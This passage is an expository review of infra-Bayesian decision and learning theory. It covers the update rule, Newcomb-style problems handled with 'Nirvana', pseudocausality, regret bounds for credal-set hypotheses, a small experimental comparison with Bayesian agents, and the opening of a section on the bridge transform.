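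An updated infradistribution therefore helps the agent carry on with a plan, but it is a poor measure of how likely the ball is to be red. The agent also needs to know how much reward it would have received in every branch that did not happen. As adamShimi notes, the update rule lets an agent work out its decisions as they come up, but it doesn't make that reward any easier to compute.

Some readers doubted that the agent should defer this much to its earlier plan. Diffractor and Vanessa motivate the rule with a fair coin that the agent sees before it says "heads" or "tails". In the first of two possible environments, the agent gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, and if the coin lands heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" earns on average 0.5 in the first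 environment and 0.75 in the second, while naming the side that came up earns 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Always saying "tails" has the better worst case, so the agent plans to do that, and it still says "tails" after it sees heads and updates.

One reader proposed a variant in which saying "heads" on heads earns 0.1 in the second environment. The agent still plans to say "tails", because always naming the side that landed would earn only 0.3 in the worst case. But once the coin has landed heads, "heads" earns at least 0.1 and "tails" might earn nothing. The reader asked why the agent should then follow the plan it made before the flip.

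Kosoy answered that one can ask the same of a Bayesian, since nothing forces people to derive their present beliefs from their old priors by Bayes' rule. The rule describes what happens if the earlier self can enforce its opinions. She added that guarantees for learning algorithms are stated relative to the prior, so an algorithm built to meet them should stay consistent with it. She allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that runs a computation and learns its result, which may have good reason to trust its later judgement over its earlier one. The usual rule applies again if the agent treats the result as another observation.

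Another reader thought dynamic consistency was too strict a requirement for a model of humans, who don't have it. He suggested that keeping plans consistent takes computation, and is worth doing only where others might exploit the inconsistency. Kosoy saw no reason to weaken a requirement that the theory already meets, while Appel said that a relaxed version would be extremely interesting if anyone found one. The requirement is reasonable for an agent designed from scratch, but doubtful in a description of people.

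### Predictors

Consistency with an earlier plan matters even more when somebody else can foresee what the agent will do. adamShimi illustrates this with Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who reads people well finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for a reward on arrival. A traveller who always does what is best from the present moment on would not pay once in the city, so the driver would foresee this and leave the traveller in the desert.

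In standard reinforcement learning theory, an environment gives probabilities for the next observation based on the actions and observations so far. The hitchhiker's world doesn't fit this description, because what happens in the desert depends on what the traveller would do in the city. It therefore depends on the traveller's policy, including the parts that cover situations that have not occurred.

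The best-known problem of this kind is Newcomb's problem. A predictor called Omega, which never makes a mistake, presents the agent with two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is opaque. The agent may take only box B or both boxes. Omega has already put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already in place and box A adds $1,000 either way. Agents who do this leave with $1,000. Evidential decision theory picks the action with the highest expected utility given that the agent takes it. It recommends taking only box B, since an agent who does so can expect to find it full.

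An infra-Bayesian agent could have Knightian uncertainty about Omega's prediction. Its hypothesis would contain one ordinary environment in which Omega predicted one box and another in which it predicted two. By itself this gives the wrong result, because the hypothesis leaves out the fact that Omega is always right. Taking only box B could yield nothing, while taking both always yields at least 1,000 dollars, so the maxmin rule favours taking both.

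### Nirvana

Kosoy and Appel add this fact back with a device they call Nirvana. For each possible policy, they define an environment in which the predictor expects that policy. None of these environments depends on the agent's actual policy. If the agent ever acts against the policy expected in its environment, it receives infinite reward. In *Belief functions and decision theory*, Nirvana is a special observation that can occur at any time, counts as infinite reward and ends the history.

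| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only B | 1,000,000 | unlimited | 1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both | unlimited | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Murphy, the imaginary adversary who picks the worst environment, never picks one in which the agent reaches Nirvana, so he has to pick the environment whose prediction is correct. The agent therefore compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes only box B.

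In response to the objection that no such paradise exists, Kosoy argues on AXRP that the assumption is consistent with everything the agent will ever see, because Omega's predictions never fail and so the agent never arrives there. She introduced the device ad hoc and later found a better reason for it. A hypothesis can declare an event impossible by assigning it an empty set of distributions. By convention the minimum over an empty set is infinity, so the theory already assigns unlimited reward to an impossible event.

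The version with losses represents a contradiction as missing probability. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the last part of Gelb's series, assigns a false prediction the contribution with no mass, whose expected loss is 0 for every loss function. Murphy maximizes expected loss in this version, so he gains nothing from a contradiction. Gelb sets the loss at 0 for receiving $1,000,000 and at 1 for receiving $1,000, so the expected loss is 0 for taking one box and 1 for taking both.

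Giving the agent infinite reward when the prediction is false works only if the agent cannot randomise and plans for the worst case. If it could toss a coin to choose between one box and two, either prediction would be wrong half the time, so the expected reward would be infinite in both environments and the agent would think it had beaten Omega. If a false prediction instead brought infinite punishment, an agent that planned for the worst case would regard every policy as equally bad. An agent that planned for the best case would behave correctly under the same punishment, because in its best case the prediction is always right. Newcomb's problem therefore gives no reason to prefer worst-case to best-case reasoning, and the argument for worst-case reasoning has to rest on the guarantees it provides.

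### Choosing a policy before the evidence

Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that looks best before any observation and follows it whatever it observes. Kosoy says on AXRP that nobody had defined this theory in full mathematical detail before infra-Bayesianism. Counterfactual mugging is the problem that most clearly separates updateless decision theory from its rivals. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 1,000,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 100 = 499,950 dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But an agent who has already seen heads can only lose by paying, so agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse.

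The update rule and Nirvana together make the infra-Bayesian agent pay. Suppose the agent planned to pay and now sees heads. In the environment where Omega expected payment, half the mass remains, and $b$, the agent's expected reward from tails, is 500,000 dollars. Paying is worth ½ × (−100) + 500,000 = 499,950 dollars, and refusing leads to Nirvana. In the environment where Omega expected a refusal, $b$ is 0, refusing is worth 0, and paying leads to Nirvana. The worst case is therefore 499,950 dollars for paying and 0 for refusing. Because the agent keeps $b$ when it updates, it does not need to commit to the policy in advance.

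In XOR blackmail, causal decision theory gets the right answer and evidential decision theory does not. A house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cause 1,000,000 dollars of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict what the owner will do, sends a letter demanding 1,000 dollars in exactly two cases: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will refuse. An evidential decision theorist who gets the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But the policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 dollars, while the policy of refusing has an expected cost of 10,000. With 1,000,000 dollars as the unit of loss, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* finds that the largest expected loss Murphy can impose on an agent that refuses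 is 0.01, so the infra-Bayesian agent refuses.

One reader of an introduction to these ideas suspected that the procedure was equivalent to evidential decision theory with zero credence in worlds where Omega errs, and that Nirvana merely hid the credences. The introduction's author agreed that the two coincide in Newcomb's problem. They differ in counterfactual mugging, because an evidential decision theorist who has seen heads no longer considers the tails branch and refuses to pay. The author added that the infra-Bayesian agent treats a hypothesis as a set of worlds and has no credences over the worlds in that set.

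The reply shows a difference from evidential decision theory, but the suspicion can be restated. An agent that chose its policy before the coin toss and assigned zero probability to false predictions would also pay in counterfactual mugging and refuse the blackmailer. This simpler rule does just as well on a single puzzle with a known set-up.

Kosoy argues for the longer route on the grounds that the puzzles assume the agent already knows how its world works. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold the hypothesis that something in its world predicts it, alongside other hypotheses, and learn from experience whether it fits. Each environment in that hypothesis is ordinary, so the agent doesn't need to model Omega, which may be far too complex for it to compute. By her account, a classical reinforcement learner that plays such games repeatedly learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem but does not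 in general reach the best reward in games of this kind. The infra-Bayesian agent reaches the payoff of updateless decision theory if its prior contains the right hypothesis and the game satisfies a condition called pseudocausality.

### Pseudocausality

The condition fails, for example, when box B is also transparent and Omega fills it if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take only box B. A plan must now specify what the agent does on seeing the box full and on seeing it empty. The table assumes that Omega correctly predicts what the agent does on seeing an empty box, since otherwise Murphy would be sending the agent to Nirvana.

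| Plan if B is empty | Plan if B is full | Omega expects "only B" and fills it | Omega expects "both" and leaves B empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only B | only B | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| only B | both | unlimited | 0 | 0 |
| both | only B | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| both | both | unlimited | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last two plans tie, so the infra-Bayesian agent has no reason to prefer either, even though against the real Omega the third would earn 1,000,000 dollars and the fourth 1,000. The tie comes from the 1,000 in the third row. In that case, Omega has wrongly predicted that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B full. Since B is empty, the agent can never prove Omega wrong, and so it never reaches Nirvana.

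Pseudocausality rules out problems like this one. It requires, roughly, that what happens does not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. In adamShimi's more exact version, if a measure over histories is possible under one policy, it must also be possible under any policy that differs from the first only in situations to which the measure gives no mass. In the transparent problem, the history "B is empty, the agent takes both" is possible under the fourth plan. The third plan acts the same way throughout that history, but the real Omega would never let it happen under that plan.

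Kosoy and Appel proved that, for hypotheses that satisfy the condition, adding Nirvana turns a hypothesis about policy-dependent worlds into one about ordinary environments, and removing Nirvana reverses the change. The agent can then reason about predictors as if they were ordinary parts of the world.

Kosoy suggests on AXRP that pseudocausality may be a reasonable standard of fairness. Every decision theory needs such a standard, since anybody can invent an Omega that punishes agents for using that theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's actions, not on the algorithm that produced them. Kosoy's standard is that the environment must not punish an agent for what it would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. She isn't sure that this is good enough. The transparent problem wasn't designed to defeat one particular theory,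 and updateless decision theory handles it, so the condition excludes a case that infra-Bayesian decision theory was supposed to cover.

A dependence that rewards the agent causes no trouble. Suppose that Omega leaves B empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B empty. If the agent plans to take only B in that case, showing it an empty box would refute the prediction. Murphy therefore has to show it a full box, and the agent can then take both boxes and collect $1,001,000.

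Adding a little noise also fixes the original transparent problem. Suppose Omega fills box B in 1 percent of cases regardless of its prediction. If Omega predicts "both", an agent that would take only B on seeing it full now has a 1 percent chance of proving Omega wrong. One percent of an unlimited reward is still unlimited, so Murphy must predict this agent correctly, and the agent's worst case rises to 1,000,000 dollars. An agent that takes both boxes whether B is full or empty has a worst case of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 dollars.

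If Omega makes no such errors, the agent can add the noise itself by occasionally doing something other than what it intended. Omega must then predict the agent's intention before any random deviation occurs, and both situations sometimes arise. Learning algorithms often need random exploration anyway, which counts in favour of this solution. Another solution is to allow infinitesimal probabilities, so that no situation has a probability of exactly zero, but this makes the mathematics much more complicated. Kosoy regards both solutions as somewhat hacky.

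The noise works in a single round only because the reward in Nirvana is infinite. If a contradiction counts as zero loss, as it does in Gelb's version, Murphy can accept a 1 percent risk of one. For example, the loss could be 1 for leaving with 1,000 dollars, about 0.001 for 1,000,000 and 0 for 1,001,000. If Omega expects the agent to choose "both" on seeing a full box, the last two plans in the table then tie again, each with an expected loss of 0.99.

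Repeating the game breaks the tie, because a contradiction also eliminates the losses of all later rounds. Each time Murphy mispredicts the agent with the third plan, only 99 percent of the remaining mass survives, so the losses from all such rounds total less than 100 however long the game lasts. Over 10,000 rounds, that averages less than 0.01 per round, while an agent that always takes both boxes loses 0.99 per round. So when losses are bounded, whether the agent has reason to act as updateless decision theory recommends can depend on whether it expects to face the same problem many times.

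## Learning from hypotheses that describe only part of the world

An agent that meets the same kind of problem many times can learn which of its hypotheses hold. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can hold without describing everything the agent observes. Suppose a machine prints an endless sequence of bits, two per round. Before each round, the agent guesses both bits and receives a reward of ½ for each correct guess. Every even-numbered bit is 0, but the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complex for the agent to model, perhaps one that no computer could simulate.

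The hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" is a credal set containing every probability distribution over sequences that puts zeros in all the even places with probability 1. The set includes distributions for odd bits that are all 0, all 1, fair coin tosses, or chosen by somebody who reads the agent's guess first. An agent that believes this hypothesis guesses 0 for every even bit and earns at least ½ per round. It needs no model of the odd bits, because in the worst case it gets them wrong whatever it guesses.

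A Bayesian hypothesis can't describe only this regularity, because a single distribution also has to give probabilities for the odd bits. Suppose a Bayesian has two hypotheses. Under the first, the even bits are 0 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9. Under the second, all bits are fair coin tosses. If the odd bits are also 0, the first hypothesis gives each pair of bits a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.25. After ten pairs, the odds have moved against the first hypothesis by a factor of about 9,500, although it was right about every even bit.

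A third hypothesis, with zeros in the even places and fair coin tosses in the odd ones, would solve the Bayesian's problem here. But the coin tosses are filler, and they affect the Bayesian's decisions. An agent left with only this hypothesis would pay 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if its guess for the next odd place is right. It would keep buying such tickets even if someone read its guesses and made it lose every time.

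Two incomplete hypotheses can also both be true, unlike two different complete distributions. For example, a second hypothesis could be that each odd-numbered bit is 1 with probability at least 0.7, whatever came before. This leaves the even-numbered bits open, so a sequence can satisfy both hypotheses. The first guarantees ½ per round and the second guarantees 0.7 × ½ = 0.35. If both are true, the true distribution lies in the intersection of the two sets, and an agent that uses the intersection as its hypothesis can count on ½ + 0.35 = 0.85.

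### Regret and learnability

Theorists measure how well an agent learns by its regret, which is how much less reward it receives than it could have received had it known the right hypothesis from the start. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret for set-valued hypotheses. In each round the agent takes an action $a$, and a hypothesis $M$ assigns to it a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over the agent's next observation. The environment may draw the observation from any distribution in the set, and which distribution it uses can depend on the action and on everything that happened before.

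Let $f^M(a)$ be the lowest expected reward of $a$ under $M$. The regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(M,T) = \max_{\theta \models M}\left(T\,\max_a f^M(a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\right),$$

where $\theta \models M$ means that the environment $\theta$ always stays within the sets of $M$. The agent is therefore up against the best worst-case value, and not against the best it could have done in hindsight. Theorists who study adversarial environments usually choose the stricter comparison with the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid it because an earlier result gives a family of problems in which regret of that kind grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

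A set of hypotheses is learnable if some algorithm keeps the total regret over $T$ rounds below a constant times $T^p$, for some $p < 1$, on every hypothesis in the set. The regret per round then shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. If the total is $\sqrt{T}$, for example, the average regret per round is 0.1 over 100 rounds and 0.01 over 10,000.

The bound applies to every true hypothesis, so the one with the highest guarantee determines how well the agent must do. This partly answers the worry about the robot whose wide hypotheses make it lock the door every night. If the robot also has the hypothesis that the chair stays put with probability at least 0.7, and that hypothesis is true, a learning algorithm with low regret brings its average reward close to 0.7 or above. In the machine example, however, an agent that has the two separate hypotheses but not their intersection is guaranteed only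 0.5 per round. It is guaranteed 0.85 only if its hypotheses include the intersection.

A single regret bound for all hypotheses usually requires some limit on how complex they can be. Without that limit, the agent can still keep its average regret over a prior low. If this average is at most $B$, a hypothesis with prior weight 0.01 has regret of at most $100B$, so the agent may take much longer to learn hypotheses it considers unlikely.

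### Traps

An agent has to try things to learn, but it can't undo all of its mistakes. A trap is an action that permanently destroys the agent's prospects. For example, suppose a machine has two levers. In one world, the left lever breaks the machine, making every later reward 0, while the right lever gives a reward of 1 per round. In the other world, the levers are swapped. Before its first pull, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. Either choice loses all the reward in one of the worlds, and tossing a coin loses half of it on average. The regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$, so no algorithm can learn this pair of hypotheses.

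Incomplete hypotheses do not remove traps. Appel and Kosoy's setting has no traps because each hypothesis assigns the same sets in every round. For such a hypothesis to be true of a machine that can break, it must allow a reward of 0 for every action in every round, because a broken machine always gives 0. Its best worst-case value is then 0, so even an agent that breaks the machine on its first pull has no regret, and the regret guarantee holds but is worthless.

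### The first bounds: imprecise bandits

In her 2024 thesis, Kosoy proved regret bounds of this kind for bandit problems, where each option is called an "arm". In a stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards. In an adversarial bandit, the rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, but if there are infinitely many arms, the reward must depend on the arm in some regular way. Kosoy requires only that the credal set dep-ends on the arm in a regular way, so the outcome can vary erratically within the set.

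She illustrates this with a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one district drive either to the beach or to the cinema, while other drivers use a road that crosses both routes. A hypothesis fixes the average number of trips on the crossing road and the average number of leisure trips, but not how the leisure trips divide between beach and cinema. The split may depend on the weather, the films showing, or the lights themselves. A small change in the lights could send all the leisure drivers to the beach, so neither classical bandit theory applies.

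Kosoy's hypotheses can constrain only the average outcome, and only through linear equations such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 0.6". "Every even-numbered bit is 0" qualifies because it sets one probability equal to 1, but "at least 0.7" doesn't because it is an inequality. A finite number of parameters must also describe the whole family of hypotheses linearly. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome and must not change too steeply.

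Inequalities can make learning very slow in this setting. Kosoy constructs a family of hypotheses that approach simple inequalities in $D$ dimensions, and shows that over $N$ rounds any algorithm's regret grows at least roughly as fast as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. The exponent is 0.78 for ten dimensions and 0.98 for a hundred. With a hundred dimensions, an agent would hardly learn at all in any realistic time.

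Her algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each hypothesis. It keeps a set of hypotheses that the evidence has not ruled out, selects the one with the highest worst-case value, and plays the best arm for that hypothesis. It repeats this arm until the average outcome would allow it to shrink the set substantially, and then discards the hypotheses that don't fit. If the optimistic hypothesis is right, the agent is already earning what it hoped for. If the arm pays less than promised, the outcomes contradict the hypothesis and the agent learns something. The regret is at most

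$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\,\sqrt{N} + D_Z^2\,C\right),$$

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. $D_Z$ is the number of dimensions of the family of hypotheses, $D_W$ is the number of equations in each hypothesis, and $C$ is the range of the reward. $S$ is the sine of an angle, and it is small if a credal set only grazes the boundary of the space of possible outcomes. $R$ measures how unevenly the equations respond to changes in the parameters and the outcome. The number of arms does not appear, so there may be infinitely many.

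Kosoy shows that any bound of this form must depend on $D_Z$, $S$ and $R$, but does not know whether it must depend on $D_W$. The regret grows only logarithmically with $N$ if the hypotheses have a "gap". Roughly, a gap means that whenever an over-optimistic hypothesis would lead the agent to a bad arm, its predictions for that arm differ from the true ones by at least a fixed amount.

### A general theory, and a market of hypotheses

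Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper drops the linear equations and allows any closed convex sets. It builds on *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the decision-estimation coefficient. The coefficient measures how much regret an agent may have to accept in a round from which it learns little. If the coefficient is small, the agent can always act so that it either has low regret or gains information.

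For credal sets, Appel and Kosoy had to change the measure of distance between a hypothesis and the agent's current beliefs. If every distribution the agent considers possible also belongs to $M$, nothing the agent expects to see could count against $M$, even if $M$ allows much more. Their distance is therefore zero when the agent's set lies inside $M$, but not necessarily when $M$ lies inside the agent's set.

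The agent also needs a way to form its current beliefs from the evidence. Appel and Kosoy use an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some wealth, and the market's odds are the agent's prediction. The algorithm sets the odds so that the total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor whose hypothesis is true profits on average whenever the odds violate that hypothesis. Its wealth can't exceed the total, so the odds can't violate a true hypothesis by much for long.

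The bettor for "every even-numbered bit is 0" accepts the market's probabilities for the odd bits and bets only on the even ones. If the market gives an even bit a ½ probability of being 0, and it comes up 0, this bettor's wealth grows by 71 percent under Appel and Kosoy's rule, whatever the odd bit was. This bettor can't lose wealth through bad guesses about odd bits, which is how the Bayesian's first hypothesis lost its weight.

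Each round adds a squared distance, which lies between 0 and 1, to the total inaccuracy. For a finite set of $n$ hypotheses, this total is at most $\ln(2n/\delta)$ with probability $1-\delta$, however many rounds the agent plays. With a thousand hypotheses and $\delta = 0.01$, that is at most about 12. This is close to what Bayesian updating achieves with complete hypotheses.

However, a prediction can be accurate in this sense and still overestimate the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some arm, the arm's actual reward is 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. The prediction agrees with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor has no reason to bet against the prediction, and the agent keeps expecting too much. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

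With $\beta$ for the bound on the total inaccuracy and $\alpha$ for the bound on the total overestimate, the regret of the whole procedure is at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon} + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is their version of the coefficient for rounds in which the inaccuracy is around $\varepsilon^2$. The hypotheses are learnable if this coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$ and the agent can predict well enough, but not if it shrinks more slowly than every power. The bounds on the speed of learning are less precise. For a coefficient that shrinks like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the upper bound on regret grows like $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound like $T^{1/2}$.

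Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to two cases. For the linear bandits of Kosoy's thesis, they reduce the dependence on the number of dimensions from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$, which matches the classical theory. The second case consists of episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states (a different $S$ from the sine above) and $A$ actions, where a credal set describes what each action may lead to. The agent treats a whole episode as one round and chooses a policy for it. Over $T$ episodes, the regret is at most

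$$\tilde{O}\!\left(H\sqrt{S^3 A T}\right), \quad\text{compared with}\quad \tilde{O}\!\left(H^2\,(SAT^2)^{1/3}\right)$$

in earlier work. One factor of $H$ comes from a different limit on the size of the rewards. If that factor, constants and logarithms are set aside, the new bound is lower only when $T$ exceeds $S^7A$. For ten states and four actions, that takes 40 million episodes. The improvement matters for the theory, because it brings the growth down to $\sqrt{T}$, but it promises little for an agent with limited experience.

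### The cost of computing

All these bounds count rounds of experience, not steps of computation. Kosoy's thesis leaves computational complexity to future work, and Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm for episodes is not computationally efficient. It remains an open question whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for episodes. Such an algorithm is known for the related problem of learning a two-player game, but it requires the agent to see the opponent's moves, an unnatural assumption when there is no actual opponent.

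The results so far show that an agent with incomplete hypotheses can learn from a reasonable amount of evidence, but not that it can do the necessary calculations. This is a serious gap, since the case against realizability started from the agent's limited computing power. An incomplete hypothesis can be much easier to state than a complete one, but the agent still has to search through many such hypotheses and find a good action for each.

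Planning with a known hypothesis is easier. The *crisp supra decision processes* in Gelb's post generalise Markov decision processes, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In the generalised version, they determine a credal set instead. The post describes an algorithm that finds an optimal policy for a fixed number of steps, and this policy depends only on the current state and the time.

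Gelb also uses these processes to simplify a model that has too many states. Suppose the robot's chair ends up by the window overnight with probability 0.1 if it starts on the left of the table, and 0.3 if it starts on the right. The robot can merge "left" and "right" into "at the table" and allow any probability from 0.1 to 0.3 for the move. If its reward depends only on the merged states, any guarantee that holds in the simplified model also holds in the full one. The merged states form a coarser ontology, and the credal set accounts for the detail it leaves out, so the robot needs to know only the range of the probabilities.

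### Experiments with small agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. A general infradistribution is an infinite set, but only its corner points are needed to find the worst case, so the program stores a finite list of a-measures. Updating creates no new corners. As a check, they gave an infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent the same prior and no Knightian uncertainty, and the two behaved identically on four two-armed bandit problems.

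In the next task, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process chooses both probabilities anew each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its average reward can fall short of the better arm's by at most 0.3 per round, while an agent that always picks the first arm can fall short by 0.5. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and they acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm.

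They also note that their agent's regret, measured against the best arm in the true environment, grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Regret would be zero under Appel and Kosoy's measure, since 0.4 is the best worst-case value. The agent doesn't learn in this task because it has no narrower hypothesis to learn.

Another test was Newcomb's problem with smaller sums, 1 dollar and 10 dollars, and a predictor that could be wrong. The agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55 percent and both boxes when it was below, which is optimal. But the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance and only had to compare policies, so the experiment shows that the program calculates correctly but doesn't show that an agent can discover that something is predicting it.

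The task that involves learning is a "trap bandit". One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the arm that gives the reward more often also sometimes gives a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky, while the two Bayesian agents assign it a probability. The greedy Bayesian takes the action with the highest expected reward. The other uses Thompson sampling: it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

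| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
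| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than Bayesians with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right one. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to high regret. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret in these worlds, so a median regret of 39.6 means 99 such pulls. The regret figures suggest that a run lasted 100 rounds.

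The prior also had to be very wrong for the Bayesian agent to choose the risky arm. The figures are consistent with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per pull in a risky world, which means an average loss of 10 per pull. Without catastrophes, the risky arm's reward is only 0.4 higher, so a greedy Bayesian that had identified it as the higher-reward arm would still avoid it if it gave the risky world a probability above 4 percent. A Bayesian with a prior of 50 percent would therefore be cautious too. The arm is also not a trap in the learning-theory sense, since an agent that loses 1,000 can still do better in the next round.

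The title is accurate if "worst-case robustness" means the lowest result across the worlds the experimenters chose and "classical RL" means these particular Bayesian agents. The tasks have two actions, a few outcomes and no state that carries over between rounds. Aryal and colleagues did not include an agent from robust reinforcement learning, an older field whose agents also plan for the worst case, so the experiments can't show what the infra-Bayesian approach adds to such planning.

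### Which beliefs does a learner need?

Much of the early theory was about the update rule. Kosoy has since said that Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, which leaves the link to reinforcement learning as the main novelty. Good learning algorithms seem to her to matter more in practice than a good update rule. The results above give this view some support, since Kosoy's bandit algorithm discards hypotheses instead of updating a-measures, and the prediction market has its own rule for moving wealth between bettors.

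She also considers it an open question how general an agent's beliefs need to be. When she said this, her work on learning pointed to sets defined by linear equations, a narrower class than credal sets. The 2025 paper has since extended the theory to all credal sets, though its bound for linear bandits still relies on equations. Physicalism, however, seems to her to work better with the beliefs that ultracontributions represent, which are more general than credal sets. She hopes a synthesis is possible but does not yet know of one, so the learning guarantees do not automatically carry over to the beliefs that physicalism uses.

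## The bridge transform: from a theory of physics to the computations it runs

Physicalism puts new demands on an agent's beliefs because it drops the assumption that the agent is separate from its environment. All the agents so far have shared this assumption, sending actions and receiving observations across a fixed boundary. Kosoy and Appel call such agents Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. On AXRP, Kosoy points out that this picture leaves out some ordinary facts, such as that something existed before the agent, that somebody built the agent, and that somebody may one day modify or destroy it.

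### What a bridge rule costs

A Cartesian agent can use a theory of physics only with a bridge rule, like the one that linked atoms to the pixels of the robot's camera. The rule must also cover the agent's actions, such as how signals to the motors turn the wheels. Physicists can state their laws briefly, but those laws do not describe what a person will see when they turn their head.

This matters because such agents usually have a simplicity prior, which gives a hypothesis less weight the longer its description is, typically halving the weight for each extra bit. They have this prior because the world seems to follow simple laws. But a hypothesis that includes a bridge rule is no longer simple, and Kosoy and Appel think the rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics do. They add that a Cartesian agent initially finds it about as plausible that it is a random clump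 of dust in outer space as that it is a robot, since the two bridge rules are about equally long.

Kosoy and Appel argue that a few thousand bits are a bigger obstacle for practical algorithms than for Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method of prediction with a simplicity prior. Solomonoff induction makes only a limited number of mistakes before it predicts as well as any given rival, and that number grows roughly in proportion to the length of the rival's description. For Thompson sampling, one known bound requires a number of rounds that grows with the square of the prior's entropy, which measures how much the agent has to find out. An agent that must guess a password of $n$ bits, and learns only whether each guess was right, may need $2^n$ attempts, which is about a thousand for ten bits and a million for twenty. A bridge rule is easier to learn than a password because nearly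 every observation gives some information about it, so the password example is a worst case rather than an estimate of the difficulty for an ordinary robot.

### The towel over the camera

Kosoy's second complaint is that a Cartesian agent takes seriously some hypotheses that a physicist would dismiss. Suppose somebody throws a towel over the robot's camera, and every pixel goes black. The robot could believe that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, then doubles. The robot's hypothesis already contains a bridge rule that defines the pixels, so adding the condition "all pixels black" takes only a few more bits.

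If the exception takes ten extra bits, it starts with about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics. It keeps that share until somebody covers the camera, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until then. A thousandth is far too high a probability for the hypothesis that covering a camera with a towel changes the laws of nature. The exception would take much longer to state in terms of physics, since it would have to describe a particular arrangement of matter that has no special role in the theory. Cartesian reasoning therefore privileges the observer by treating events that are simple from the agent's point of view as important to the world at large.

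### Origins and hostile simulations

People also use theories about their own origins. Evolution explains why humans exist, which is evidence for it, and it also predicts that heavy use of antibiotics will make bacteria resistant. A Cartesian agent could learn about resistance by watching bacteria, but it could not count its own existence as evidence for anything, because its hypotheses only describe what it observes given that it exists.

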